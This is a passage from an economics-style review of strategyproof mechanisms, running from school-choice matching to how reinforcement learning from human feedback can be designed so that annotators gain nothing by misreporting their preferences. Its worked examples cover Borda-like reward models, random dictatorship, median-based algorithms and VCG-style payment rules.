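Participants could learn the algorithm without understanding why honesty was safe. After the usual explanation, 76 percent worked out a result correctly on their first try, but they scored barely better on the strategyproofness test than people who had learned almost nothing. The menu description worked best when it left out how to calculate the menu.

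Even the best description raised honest ranking by only 11 percentage points. Understanding seems to help only once it is nearly complete. Participants who scored below about 75 percent on the test were honest roughly half the time, while most groups above about 80 percent were honest in 80 to 100 percent of rounds. If an AI developer published its rule for combining feedback, the rule would be easier to check, but annotators who read it might still not believe that honest answers were safe.

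Plain advice may help more than an explanation, though the evidence is less certain. Medical students who had received advice from the residency match's website were about 10 percentage points more likely to report honestly, after allowing for other differences between them. This doesn't prove that the advice worked, because careful students may be more likely to look for it. Advice from fellow students had no clear benefit, and much of it was wrong. The Israeli organizers repeatedly gave advice similar to the website's, yet about a fifth of the lists that could reveal the obvious mistake contained it.

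The wording of the choice can also affect honesty. Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, studied a game between a manager and workers in which honesty and a form of misreporting were both safe, but the misreporting suited the workers better. Workers were more honest when the game presented a false report as an explicit lie. This wording might work less well in a school match, where many parents misreport because they think it is good strategy.

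### The case for the Boston mechanism

Making honesty safe can also prevent families from showing how strongly they prefer one school to another, since a ranked list gives only the order. Under the Boston mechanism, a family can show that it cares a lot about getting into a popular school by ranking it first, because doing so risks its chances at other schools. Deferred acceptance removes that risk, so ranking a school first no longer shows how much the family cares. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Yeon-Koo Che and Yosuke Yasuda made this argument in 2011.

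Suppose three students all prefer school X to Y and Y to Z. Each school has one seat and admits by lottery. The numbers show how much each student values each school:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Student 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Student 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Under deferred acceptance, all three students honestly submit the same list, and each has a one-in-three chance at each school, worth 3⅓ on average. Under the Boston mechanism, student 3 does better by ranking Y first and getting it for certain, which is worth 4. Students 1 and 2 still report honestly, and each has an even chance of getting X or Z, worth 4 on average. All three are therefore better off than under deferred acceptance.

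This result depends on the students having the same order of preference and the schools having no priorities. With priorities, strategic families can gain at the expense of honest ones, as Boston's experience suggests. Still, *Ex Ante Efficiency in School Choice Mechanisms* reports a laboratory experiment in a symmetric setting where the Boston mechanism gave participants better results than deferred acceptance. Honesty did not clearly improve results in Chen and Sönmez's experiment either. They had ranked the three rules by efficiency, but *A Comment On: School Choice: An Experimental Study* (Calsamiglia, Haeringer and Klijn, 2009) repeated their simulations with many more combinations of students' lists and found that no rule was significantly more efficient than the other two.

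Freer and colleagues found that another rule that isn't strategyproof had a clearer drawback, leaving half of the participants with justified envy. The rule ignores priorities and assigns schools to minimize the sum of their positions on families' lists. Even with widespread misreporting, though, the schools parents got averaged 2.35 on their true rankings, where 1 is the favorite, compared with 2.84 under deferred acceptance.

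The Boston mechanism's advantage also depends on families knowing their chances. If student 1 wrongly believes she can't get X and ranks Y first, she competes with student 3 for Y. Student 1's average result falls to 1 and student 3's to 2, both worse than under deferred acceptance, while student 2 is certain to get X.

Beliefs about admission chances also affect how economists measure what families want. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a survey, explains that economists can treat each family's list as a choice among lotteries. A family that gives up a good chance at one school for a poor chance at another must value the second school much more, if it has judged those chances correctly.

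Nikhil Agarwal and Paulo Somaini applied this approach to Cambridge, Massachusetts, which used a version of the Boston mechanism. They estimated that if families knew their chances of admission and submitted the best possible lists, the average student would be slightly better off under Cambridge's mechanism than under deferred acceptance. The advantage shrank when they allowed for families having mistaken beliefs about their chances.

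Adam Kapor, Christopher Neilson and Seth Zimmerman asked families in New Haven, Connecticut, what they thought their chances were of getting into particular schools. The families' answers differed from the real chances and helped explain their choices. Taking these errors into account, the researchers estimated that deferred acceptance would leave families better off on average than the city's existing system. If they had assumed that families knew their chances, they would have reached the opposite conclusion.

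The two studies disagree less than their results suggest, because both find that mistaken beliefs weaken the case for the Boston mechanism. The New Haven study is probably the better guide for a district that knows little about its families' beliefs, since it measured those beliefs instead of assuming them. But when comparing the Boston mechanism with deferred acceptance, both studies assume that everyone reports honestly under deferred acceptance, which is doubtful given the evidence on misreporting. This assumption would matter little if misreports changed as few outcomes in a real district as they did in the experiment with parents.

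## Why honest reporting is easier to secure for private outcomes than for shared ones

Some families misreport under deferred acceptance, even though the rule gives them no reason to. A developer who trains one model for everybody usually can't remove annotators' incentive to misreport. A school match produces private outcomes, because each child gets her own seat and, economists assume, cares only about that seat. Everyone who uses a single AI model gets the same behavior, so the outcome is shared.

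### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose a group must choose one option for all its members. Each member may rank the options in any order, and a rule picks the winner from these rankings without using chance. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973, and Mark Satterthwaite independently in 1975, that if at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed person's favorite wins whatever the others report.

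The theorem does not apply when there are only two options. A majority vote is then strategyproof, because a voter who backs the option she likes less can only help it win. Using chance, or limiting how people may rank the options, can also avoid the theorem. But a developer could build far more than three different models, and people can disagree about them in almost any way, so the theorem applies to AI feedback unless the developer takes steps to avoid it.

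Under any other rule, somebody could sometimes gain by lying, though the theorem doesn't establish how often. Conitzer and colleagues point out that people may have less reason to manipulate a rule if they don't know how it works or what others want. But they add that a developer often can't guarantee this ignorance, just as secrecy often can't guarantee computer security.

Letting people choose in turn shows why honest reporting is easier to secure when outcomes are private. Suppose three students choose among three schools with one seat each. The first takes her favorite, the second picks from the other two, and the third gets what is left. No student gains by passing over the school she most prefers among those left. The third student may be unlucky, but if all three have different favorites, each gets her own. Now suppose three annotators choose in turn among three versions of a model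 that all of them will use. The first annotator's pick settles the outcome for all three, so the same rule is now a dictatorship.

Root and Ahn (2020), in *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms*, explain the difference by treating private and shared outcomes as one kind of problem. Everyone receives an object, and the two cases differ only in which combinations of objects are possible. A school can't take more children than it has seats, whereas with a shared outcome everyone must receive the same thing. People are in conflict when they can't all have their favorites. For two people, an efficient and strategyproof rule amounts to a decision about who gets her favorite in each possible conflict.

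Suppose Nora and Omar must share version 1, 2 or 3 of a model. Their favorites can differ in six ways. Say the rule for choosing a version gives Nora her favorite when she wants 1 and Omar wants 2, but gives Omar his when she wants 1 and he wants 3. If Omar's true order is 2, 3, 1, he gets version 1 by reporting honestly, but he can get version 3, which he prefers to 1, by claiming it is his favorite. To prevent this, the rule must favor the same person in both cases. The same argument applies to any two cases in which one person's favorite stays the same. Such pairs link all six cases, so the rule must favor the same person whenever their favorites differ.

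If Nora and Omar instead each want a seat at one of three schools, and each school has one seat, they conflict only when they have the same favorite. There are three possible conflicts, one for each school, and neither person can switch from one to another alone because both favorites would have to change. The rule can therefore assign first claim to each school separately, for example by giving Nora first claim to one school and Omar first claim to the other two. This makes eight efficient and strategyproof rules for the schools, compared with only two in the shared model, both of which are dictatorships.

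The theorem doesn't cover school assignment, even though a complete assignment of students to schools is also a single outcome, and three students and three seats allow six such assignments, well above the minimum of three options. Olson (1991), in *Dominant and Nash Strategy Mechanisms for the Assignment Problem*, explains why. The theorem requires that people be able to rank outcomes in any order, and a student who cares only about her own school can't hold most of those orders. If she wants school X, she is equally happy with both assignments that send her there, so neither can be her single favorite.

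Even private outcomes sometimes allow little choice of rule. Root and Ahn show that when students must pair up as roommates, the only efficient rules that no individual or group can manipulate are versions of choosing in turn. The same is true when each person can receive a bundle of two or more items. School assignment allows other rules as long as some schools are scarce, and this flexibility helped make the school systems possible.

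### One result on every menu

The menu result in Wojtowicz and colleagues gives another view of the same difficulty. Under this result, a mechanism is strategyproof exactly when each participant gets her favorite item from a menu fixed by the others' reports. Every strategyproof mechanism has such menus because a participant's menu is everything she could get by changing her own report, with the others' reports fixed. Since honesty is her best strategy, an honest report must get her the best item on that menu.

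In a match, the students' menus can lead them to different items. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* gives a simple way to find a student's menu under top trading cycles, which is to carry out every trade that doesn't involve her and see which schools are left. In the earlier swap example, students A and C like school Y best and B likes X best, while A has the highest priority at X and B has it at Y. No trade can happen unless both A and B take part, so each of their menus contains all three schools. But A and B can trade without C, which leaves only school Z on C's menu. A picks Y, B picks X and C gets Z, so no two students pick the same seat.

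A shared model has to be the best item on every participant's menu. This is possible when there are only two options. Suppose three people vote on whether a model should answer a certain query, and two of them say yes. For each yes voter, the other two votes are split, so her menu contains both options and she picks yes. The no voter faces two yes votes, so her menu contains only yes. Yes is therefore the best item on all three menus. With three or more options and no limits on people's rankings, the theorem allows this only if one person's menu contains every option that can win and everyone else's menu contains only the option the first person picks.

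### What still works for a shared model

Wojtowicz and colleagues find more possibilities by assuming that preferences have a simple structure. In their model, an AI system faces many queries and chooses between two responses to each. A response has measurable features, and each person's benefit from it is a weighted sum of those features. A person's total benefit is the average over all queries, so what she gains on one query doesn't depend on how the system handles the others.

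A developer can then hold a separate vote on every query. The developer can use majority rule, or any other rule under which an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely to be chosen and a unanimous vote always wins. A participant does best by voting for the response she prefers on each query, and she casts all those votes at once by reporting her preferences honestly.

These votes record which response a person prefers but not how strongly. If strength counted, people would have a reason to exaggerate it. Ignoring it can be costly, as a small example shows. Three people vote on three sensitive queries, and the table gives the response each prefers and the points she gains if the model gives it:

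| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Answer (5) | Refuse (1) | Refuse (1) |
| Person 2 | Refuse (1) | Answer (5) | Refuse (1) |
| Person 3 | Refuse (1) | Refuse (1) | Answer (5) |

By majority vote the model refuses all three queries, and each person gets 2 points. If it answered all three, each would get 5. Acting alone, nobody can gain by voting dishonestly. But persons 1 and 2 could agree to support each other's query, which would give each of them 6 points and leave person 3 with nothing. Strategyproofness doesn't protect against such deals, so a developer using this kind of vote would also have to worry about annotators who coordinate.

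The other rule that gives participants no reason to misreport is random dictatorship, which draws one participant at random and adopts her favorite outcome. A participant who is drawn gets what she wants by reporting honestly, and the reports of those who aren't drawn have no effect. The developer only has to fix each participant's chance of being drawn before the reports come in.

In this model, drawing a new person for every query gives each participant the same expected benefit as drawing one person for all of them. In the example, the AI would answer each query a third of the time and everyone would expect 3 points, more than under majority voting but well short of 5. The developer doesn't need to run the lottery, because Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single AI model can give everyone the same expected benefit, or come as close to it as desired, by varying its responses. People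 would probably find this easier to accept than a model built to one randomly chosen annotator's taste, although the two are equivalent only for people who don't mind risk.

Random dictatorship can still do very badly. Suppose nine people slightly prefer that a model refuse a query, by 1 point each, and a tenth person prefers an answer by 100 points. Always answering would produce 91 more points in total than always refusing. Under random dictatorship, the model answers only one time in ten, which gains about 9 of those 91 points on average. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible total.

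Such extreme cases did not appear in real data on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot responses. In all four, random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible total benefit, and it lost less where majorities were larger. People in the kidney and food data mostly agreed about what was better but differed in how much they cared, while people in the trolley and chatbot data often wanted opposite things. Among 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses, random dictatorship, ordinary RLHF and the rule that maximizes total benefit each left some worse off than a model that picked responses by coin flip.

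Ordinary RLHF is closely related to these rules. If annotators always choose the response they prefer, and the training queries resemble those the model will later face, then a model fitted to the pooled comparisons has the same average effect as picking each response with probability equal to its share of the votes on that query, which makes it strategyproof. In the earlier Borda example, a single false ranking changed the winner because the top-scoring response won outright, but this model varies its responses roughly in line with the votes. Real RLHF is probably somewhere between the two, because its last training step pushes the model toward high-scoring responses.

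The result also fails when annotators waver. An annotator who only slightly prefers one response might honestly choose it 60 percent of the time. If she chooses it every time, she moves the model further toward her preference, so she gains by exaggerating. Learning algorithms that guard against this have their own drawbacks.

Honest voting on each query also depends on people judging the queries separately. Suppose a voter wants a model to write arguments for both sides of a political dispute, would next prefer that it write for neither, and most dislikes it helping only one. If the other voters have already decided that it will refuse one side, she should vote for it to refuse the other too, even though she wants it to help both. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that when people can have any preferences over outcomes, classical results leave random dictatorship as the only strategyproof option.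 This is a weak basis for claiming that honesty can be made safe for AI feedback in general, since people clearly care about consistency between a model's responses.

### The median and its limits

Some shared decisions allow a less drastic rule because people's preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options lie along a line, and each person has a favorite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Choosing the median of everyone's favorite points is then strategyproof.

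In Conitzer and colleagues' example, three evaluators think a response deserves a 3, a 6 and a 6, and they have preferences of this kind about its final rating. Under the median, each evaluator's menu runs from the lower to the higher of the other two ratings. The first evaluator's menu contains only 6, because the other two ratings are both 6. Each of the others can get anything from 3 to 6 and picks 6. The shared result, 6, is therefore the best item on all three menus.

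In RLHF, though, an evaluator may want more than a final rating close to her own, because ratings matter mostly for comparing responses. She can then gain by misreporting, even though the median is strategyproof for each response taken alone. Suppose she thinks one response deserves a 7 and another a 6. Her two colleagues rate the first response 5 and 9, and both give the second an 8. If she is honest, the first response has a median of 7 and loses to the second, which has a median of 8. If she gives the first response a 10, its median rises to 9 and it wins.

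People's preferences about a model also don't fit well on a single line. They care about accuracy, tone, length, caution and political slant, and two users who agree about one may disagree about the rest. A developer could take the median on each dimension separately, but this encourages honest reporting only if a person's ideal on one dimension doesn't depend on the others. Suppose a user would most like a frank model that gives long answers, but would want short answers from a cautious model because the extra length would mostly be warnings. If the other users' reports make the model cautious, she does better by claiming to prefer short answers.

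Stanford's textbook chapter gives a more serious example of this dependence. Developers often ask annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, but the two can't always be separated because a very helpful response may carry some risk of harm. Economists have also tried assuming that preferences follow other natural patterns instead of a line. Olson cites a result by Lin Zhou that extends the impossibility to public goods even when preferences are continuous and convex, which roughly means that small changes matter little and people like compromises. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a similar result for rules that use chance, where random dictatorship is the only rule left under one natural version of single-peaked preferences in many dimensions. The median is therefore useful for a narrow question with one scale, such as how long a model's answers should usually be, but it isn't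 a general way to combine views about a model's behavior.

### Personal models and effects on other people

A developer could instead give each person her own model, which would turn the shared outcome back into private ones. In one way this is easier than assigning schools, because giving one person the model she wants doesn't stop anyone else from getting theirs. Everyone can choose from all the models the developer can build, so there are no conflicts to settle and no one gains by lying. Wojtowicz and colleagues mention one way to do this, by fitting a small add-on to a common model for each person.

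Conitzer and colleagues consider separate systems for groups of people who disagree. A developer could fix the groups in advance, for example by country, or collect feedback first and group people by their answers. Members of a group still share one model, so the theorem applies within each group. Grouping people by their answers also gives them a new reason to misreport.

Suppose six people say how frank they want a model to be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 1, 1, 5, 6, 6 and 9. The developer puts everyone who answers 5 or less in one group and the rest in another, then gives each group a model set to its median answer. The person who wants a 5 gets a model at 1. If she says 6, she joins the franker group and gets a model at 6, much closer to what she wants. Taking the median is strategyproof within a fixed group, but this way of forming the groups lets her gain by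 misreporting.

Personal models raise a harder problem if people care about more than their own model. Caring about others can undo strategyproofness even in school assignment. In the example of the missed swap, student C applies unsuccessfully to school Y and ends up at Z under deferred acceptance. If C had listed only Z, C would still have got Z, and A and B would have got their first choices. A selfish student has no reason to leave Y off the list, but C might if A is a friend.

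No other stable rule avoids the problem. *The Strong Effects of Weak Externalities on School Choice* proves that once students also care about where others go, even if their own school always comes first, there are cases in which no stable mechanism is strategyproof. Fonseca-Mairena and Triossi (2019), in *Incentives and Implementation in Marriage Markets with Externalities*, prove a similar result for markets that pair people from two sides. If people care about other pairs as well as their own, no stable mechanism can make honesty the best strategy even for one side. These results probably matter little to school districts, because C would need to know a lot about other families' lists to help A in this way. But they show that the protection for honest families depends partly on the assumption that families care only about their own placements.

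That assumption is much less plausible for AI. Conitzer and colleagues warn that separate systems may have to interact and could come into conflict. If two people's AI agents bargain over a price, each person's result depends on both agents. The best instructions for one agent may then depend on how the other behaves, so people can no longer assume that honesty is safe whatever others report.

People also care about what strangers' models do. Stanford's chapter calls such preferences nosy, with examples such as not wanting anyone to get instructions for building a bomb. It illustrates the difficulty with a paradox that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. Prude would like nobody to read a scandalous book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have it go unread. If each man controls his own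 reading, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, yet both would prefer that Prude read it instead. Personal models could likewise lead to a result that everyone likes less than some alternative.

Nosy preferences don't by themselves give anyone a reason to lie about what she wants from her own model, as long as her answers affect nobody else's. But they do give people a reason to demand limits on all models, such as a list of requests that every model must refuse. Developers can let each user choose the tone and length of a model's replies, but these limits would apply to everyone, so they are a shared outcome. A yes-or-no vote on each proposed limit would be strategyproof only if people's views on one limit didn't depend on which others passed.

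## Methods for making AI feedback strategyproof and what they cost

A developer who trains one model for many people can try to make it safe for them to give honest feedback, either by changing the rule that combines their judgments in training or by charging them for their influence over the result. Changing the rule can produce a worse model, and in theory it can waste nearly all the benefit a model could bring. In tests on real preferences, a simple strategyproof rule wasted between 16 and 42 percent of that benefit.

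### The voting rule inside RLHF

Ordinary RLHF already combines judgments by something close to a voting rule, because an idealized reward model ranks responses as the Borda count would. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. If a response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn rival, the best-fitting reward scores $r$ satisfy

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}\right]$$

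where $z$ is the randomly drawn rival. The left side is how often response $y$ actually wins, and the right side is how often the fitted scores predict that it wins. If the two differed, changing $y$'s score would improve the fit. The right side increases with $r(y)$, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score. The equation goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

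Annotators usually label pairs instead of submitting rankings, so a false ranking becomes a set of false labels. Suppose seven annotators compare every pair among four responses, and their true preferences are as follows:

| Number of annotators | True ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | B, A, C, D |
| 1 | D, C, A, B |
| 1 | D, C, B, A |

Each response is in 21 comparisons. If everyone is honest, A wins 14 of them and B wins 13, so A gets the highest score. But if one of the two annotators who like B best falsely labels C and D as better than A, A's wins drop to 12 and B gets the highest score. All her labels in comparisons involving B are honest, so a developer who checked only the labels for the winning response would find nothing wrong.

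Even after this lie, A beats each of the other three responses by four votes to three. A developer who first reduced each comparison to a majority label would still favor A. This is equivalent to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. Nash learning from human feedback, a newer method that trains a model whose responses are preferred at least half the time against any rival model, would also favor A. But neither method is safe against manipulation in general. If both of B's supporters tell the same lie, A loses to C and D, and under the Copeland rule B and C tie for first place.

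### What one dishonest annotator can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) analyzes how much harm such lies can do. In its setup, each of $k$ annotators compares the responses in $n$ pairs chosen in advance. Responses have measurable features, such as length or humor, and each annotator has a private weight for each feature. Her benefit from a response is the weighted sum of its features. Her labels are noisy, as in the Bradley–Terry model. A dishonest annotator invents false weights and labels all her pairs as someone with those weights would. She cares only about how the trained AI behaves, and the developer wants to maximize welfare, the annotators' average benefit.

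In one example, two annotators compare two responses. Response a has half a unit of each of two features, and response b has three-quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. Annotator 1 cares only about the first feature and annotator 2 only about the second, each with a weight of 1. Response a is worth ½ to each of them, for a total of 1, and b is worth a total of ¾, so a wins if both report honestly. If annotator 1 claims to dislike the second feature, with a weight of −1, then a appears to be worth nothing to her and b wins. Her benefit rises from ½ to ¾, while the true total falls from 1 to ¾.

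A rule that protects the worst-off person has the same weakness. The existing method MaxMin-RLHF looks for the model that most satisfies the least satisfied group. Suppose annotator 2 now gives both features a weight of ½. Honest reports again lead to a, which gives each annotator half a point, whereas b would give annotator 2 only ⅜. But if annotator 1 tells the same lie as before, a seems to give her nothing, so the method switches to b, which she prefers.

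The losses can be much larger. In a simplified version of another of their examples, ten annotators care only about feature 1 and an eleventh cares only about feature 2, all with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about feature 3. Response a has 0.99 units of feature 1, so it is worth 9.9 points in total. Response b has 0.01 units of feature 2 and a full unit of feature 3, so it is really worth only 0.01 points. If the eleventh annotator claims to give feature 3 a weight of 10, response b appears to be worth 10 points and wins. She gains 0.01 points, and the other ten lose all 9.9 of theirs.

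This lie works only because she can claim to care ten times as much as anyone else and knows that a feature nobody wants comes with the response she prefers. If a developer scaled everyone's weights to the same overall size, response b would lose by a wide margin. But scaling wouldn't stop annotator 1 in the first example, where b would still beat a by about 0.53 to 0.50. So simple safeguards can limit the damage from exaggeration without making honesty everyone's best strategy.

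### The worst case for a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare.

The proof turns elections into RLHF problems. Each annotator ranks a set of responses and gets a benefit of 1 from her favorite, just under 1 from her second choice and almost nothing from the rest. Her weights here contain no more information than her ranking, so a strategyproof training method acts as a strategyproof voting rule. The proof then applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to rules that use chance, under which a strategyproof voting rule must always pick the same annotator's favorite, choose between two responses fixed in advance, or draw lots among rules of these two kinds.

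Suppose every annotator has a different favorite, but they all share a second choice that would give each of them nearly 1 point. A rule that adopts one annotator's favorite never picks this compromise, and a rule that chooses between two fixed responses can pick it only if it is one of the two. The proof allows for many possible compromises, so at least one of them has almost no chance of being picked. When that one is the shared second choice, the method gives one annotator her favorite and the others almost nothing.

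The table shows the result when the compromise is worth 0.99 to each annotator, and also when it is worth only 0.6. Random dictatorship always produces a total of 1 here:

| Annotators | Value of the compromise to each | Best total | Total under random dictatorship | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 1 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 9.9 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 1 | 17% |

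With two annotators, a strategyproof method can lose about half the achievable welfare, and with ten it can lose about nine-tenths. The proof covers only the worst case, although the paper's abstract states that any strategyproof method "must perform k-times worse". If all the annotators had the same favorite, random dictatorship would lose nothing. 10,000 annotators would reach the bound only if they had 10,000 different favorites, each almost worthless to everyone else, and a compromise that all of them liked nearly as much as their own favorite.

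When no response can give anyone negative utility, random dictatorship also never does worse than the bound. Each annotator has a $1/k$ chance of getting her favorite response, and the best possible total is at most the sum of what everyone would get from their favorites. The guarantee disappears when a model can leave people worse off than a baseline would. This is why Wojtowicz and colleagues, who measure benefits against a model that picks responses by coin flip, find no lower limit on random dictatorship's performance.

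### Taking the median of people's weights

To do better than the bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption and build an algorithm around the median. It works in four steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights separately from her own labels.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that probably contains her reported weights. The region shrinks as she labels more pairs.
3. For each feature, find the median of the annotators' weights. Do this for every combination of weights within the regions, which gives a set of possible medians.
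4. Score each candidate model by the lowest welfare it could have under any of those medians, and choose the model with the highest such score.

The median has the same appeal here as it did for ratings, because an annotator can't drag it toward her by exaggerating. Suppose the developer knows what weights three annotators report for two features:

| | Humor | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 5 | −1 |
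| Annotator 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Annotator 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Median | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The median on humor is negative and the median on length is positive, so the algorithm trains a model with the least humor and the longest answers. Annotator 1 wants more humor, but the median on humor would stay at −1 even if she claimed a weight of 500. If the developer used averages instead of medians, the model would be as humorous as possible, and annotator 3 could reverse that by claiming a weight of −20.

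The table also shows a drawback of using the median. The annotators' weights on humor add up to 2, so a humorous model would bring more total benefit. Like a majority vote, the median ignores how strongly annotator 1 feels.

The assumption is that the developer can adjust each feature independently, so a model could combine any amount of humor with any length of answer. Only the sign of each median then matters, and the algorithm amounts to a separate vote on whether the model should have more or less of each feature. This removes the conflict behind the $1/k$ bound, where giving one annotator her favorite meant denying the others theirs. The assumption seems doubtful for the choices people argue about most. A model that gives more detail on dangerous topics is likely to be less safe, and no training method can fully separate that detail from the loss of safety.

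Real developers see only labels, which makes the algorithm only approximately strategyproof. If an annotator slightly prefers more humor, her labels may by chance suggest that she prefers less. She can prevent this by exaggerating. The most she can gain by lying is proportional to

$$\kappa \sqrt{d/n}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of pairs she labels. Halving this limit takes four times as many labels. The factor $\kappa$ is smaller when her pairs give information about every way the model could behave. Guarantees for ordinary RLHF usually require good data only about the best model, but a lie could push training toward almost any model, so the developer needs data on all of them. Annotators can't affect $\kappa$ because they don't choose the pairs.

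The welfare guarantee is more demanding. The upper limit on the shortfall from the best model has two parts, one proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$ and the other to $k\sqrt{d/n}$. Quadrupling the number of annotators halves the first part but quadruples the second. Halving the second part as well would require each annotator to label 64 times as many pairs, which makes 256 times as many labels in all. The real requirement may be lower, since these are only upper limits.

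The first part also depends on an assumption that doesn't hold in general, that the median of many annotators' weights is close to their average. This is true if opinions are spread evenly on both sides of the average. But suppose nine-tenths of annotators give a feature a weight of −1 and the rest give it a weight of 100. The median is then −1 and the average is 9.1, however many annotators take part, so the algorithm would give the feature a weight with the wrong sign. The claim that it approaches the best model is therefore safest for questions without a small minority who hold very strong opinions. The body of the paper consists of proofs and includes no experiment to show how often real opinions are this lopsided.

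### Charging for influence

Using the median makes exaggeration pointless, but the result does not reflect how much people care. A payment rule can account for this because people who claim to care more also pay more. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents such a rule for a platform that trains one model for several groups of clients, such as departments of a company or hospitals in the same city with different specialties.

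Each group reports its size and a reward model representing its preferences. The platform picks the model that maximizes the members' total benefit, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, this rule gives groups a reason to lie. If a group finds some responses better than others but none completely worthless, it can always gain by understating the value of its least favorite one, whatever the other groups report. They show that groups can also gain by lying in most of the remaining cases.

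Suppose two departments share a model that gives short answers half the time and detailed answers the other half. Department 1 values short answers at $1,000 and detailed ones at $500, and department 2 has the opposite preferences. If both report honestly, the two kinds of answer have equal total value, so the model stays as it is and each department gets $750 of benefit. Suppose also that the model would give one kind of answer three-quarters of the time if its total reported value were $500 higher than the other's. Department 1 can give short answers this lead by claiming that detailed answers are worth nothing to it. This raises its benefit to $875 and lowers department 2's to $625.

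The remedy is to charge each group for its effect on everyone else:

$$p_i = W_{-i}(\text{model trained without } i) - W_{-i}(\text{model trained with everyone})$$

Here $W_{-i}$ is the total reported benefit of all groups except $i$, minus the penalty for changing the model. If department 1 weren't there, department 2 would have a model that gave detailed answers three-quarters of the time, worth $875 to it, with a penalty of about $60. If department 1 takes part honestly, department 2 gets $750 and there is no penalty, so department 1 pays about $65. Lying is more expensive:

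| Department 1's report | Benefit | Charge | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $750 | $65 | $685 |
| Claims detailed answers are worth nothing | $875 | $250 | $625 |

The charge works because it gives each group the same goal as the platform. A group's net benefit equals the total benefit to all groups, including its own true benefit, minus the penalty and an amount that its report can't affect. The group therefore wants the platform to maximize the true total after the penalty, which the platform does only if the group is honest. This is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a standard payment rule in economics. It makes honesty about both size and preferences the best strategy, and no honest group loses by taking part.

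Sun and colleagues prove that, for common versions of the training goal, any other payment rule that makes honesty safe and never pays a group must charge at least as much, so the platform can't lower the charges by changing the formula. The platform also can't give department 1's payment to department 2 as compensation, because department 2 would then have a reason to exaggerate its loss. The method works only for goals that add up people's benefits, which excludes the MaxMin goal of protecting the worst-off.

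Calculating the exact charges takes one extra training run per group, to find out what the model would have been without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The platform can compare the final model with versions saved during the main run, which adds almost no computation but no longer strictly guarantees that honesty is best. It can also stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but sometimes requires the platform to pay a group. If the platform's estimate of each group's reward model is never off by more than $\epsilon$, a group can gain at most $2\epsilon$ per member by misreporting its preferences.

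The rule was tested on Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, in two tasks with two simulated groups each. In one task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humorous ones. In the other, the groups wanted different qualities in summaries of Reddit posts. Without charges, a group gained by overstating its size or exaggerating how much it differed from the other group. Adding charges made honesty the best strategy in every case. The experiment tried only those two kinds of lies, and the groups were reward models instead of people. Since the theory already guaranteed that the charges would work, the experiment mainly shows that simple lies can benefit a group in practice.

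The charges would fall on clients with budgets, who might accept them as a way to divide the cost of training. But developers pay annotators for their judgments, and charging annotators for their influence over a public chatbot would probably drive most of them away and leave those with a strong interest in the result. Wealthier clients could also buy influence. A group that valued the model at five times as much money per member as the platform assumes would do best to claim five times its real size and pay the higher charge.

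School districts and kidney exchanges allocate places and organs without prices, so they offer no precedent for such charges. The closest parallel is the proposed points system for hospitals in kidney exchange, which relies on hospitals using the platform repeatedly. A company that regularly retrained a shared model for the same departments could perhaps charge them in points. Points would not work for a one-time survey of the public, because people who didn't expect to take part again would have no use for them.

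### Losses on real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues measured what random dictatorship would cost on four sets of real choices. They estimated each person's preferences from the choices she had made, then compared the resulting welfare with the best possible:

| Type of choice | Welfare lost | Average majority margin | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
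| Which chatbot response is better | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| Who should receive donated food | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Whom to save in a trolley problem | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

A margin of 66 points means that people split 83 to 17 on an average question. The loss grows as the margins shrink, because a randomly drawn person is then more likely to hold a minority view. The last column shows how well the estimated preferences predicted held-out choices. For trolley problems, which have the largest loss in the table, the predictions were only a little better than a coin flip, so that loss is also the least certain. The food figures come from only 19 people.

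These losses are far from the worst case. With the 2,387 people who compared chatbot responses, the $1/k$ bound would allow a strategyproof method to keep as little as 0.04 percent of the maximum welfare, but random dictatorship kept 74 percent. The two figures rest on different assumptions about preferences and measure welfare from different baselines, but the gap is so large that the bound is a poor guide to what developers should expect. By a loosely similar measure, New York's high school match fell 20 percent short of the assignment that would have maximized students' total satisfaction.

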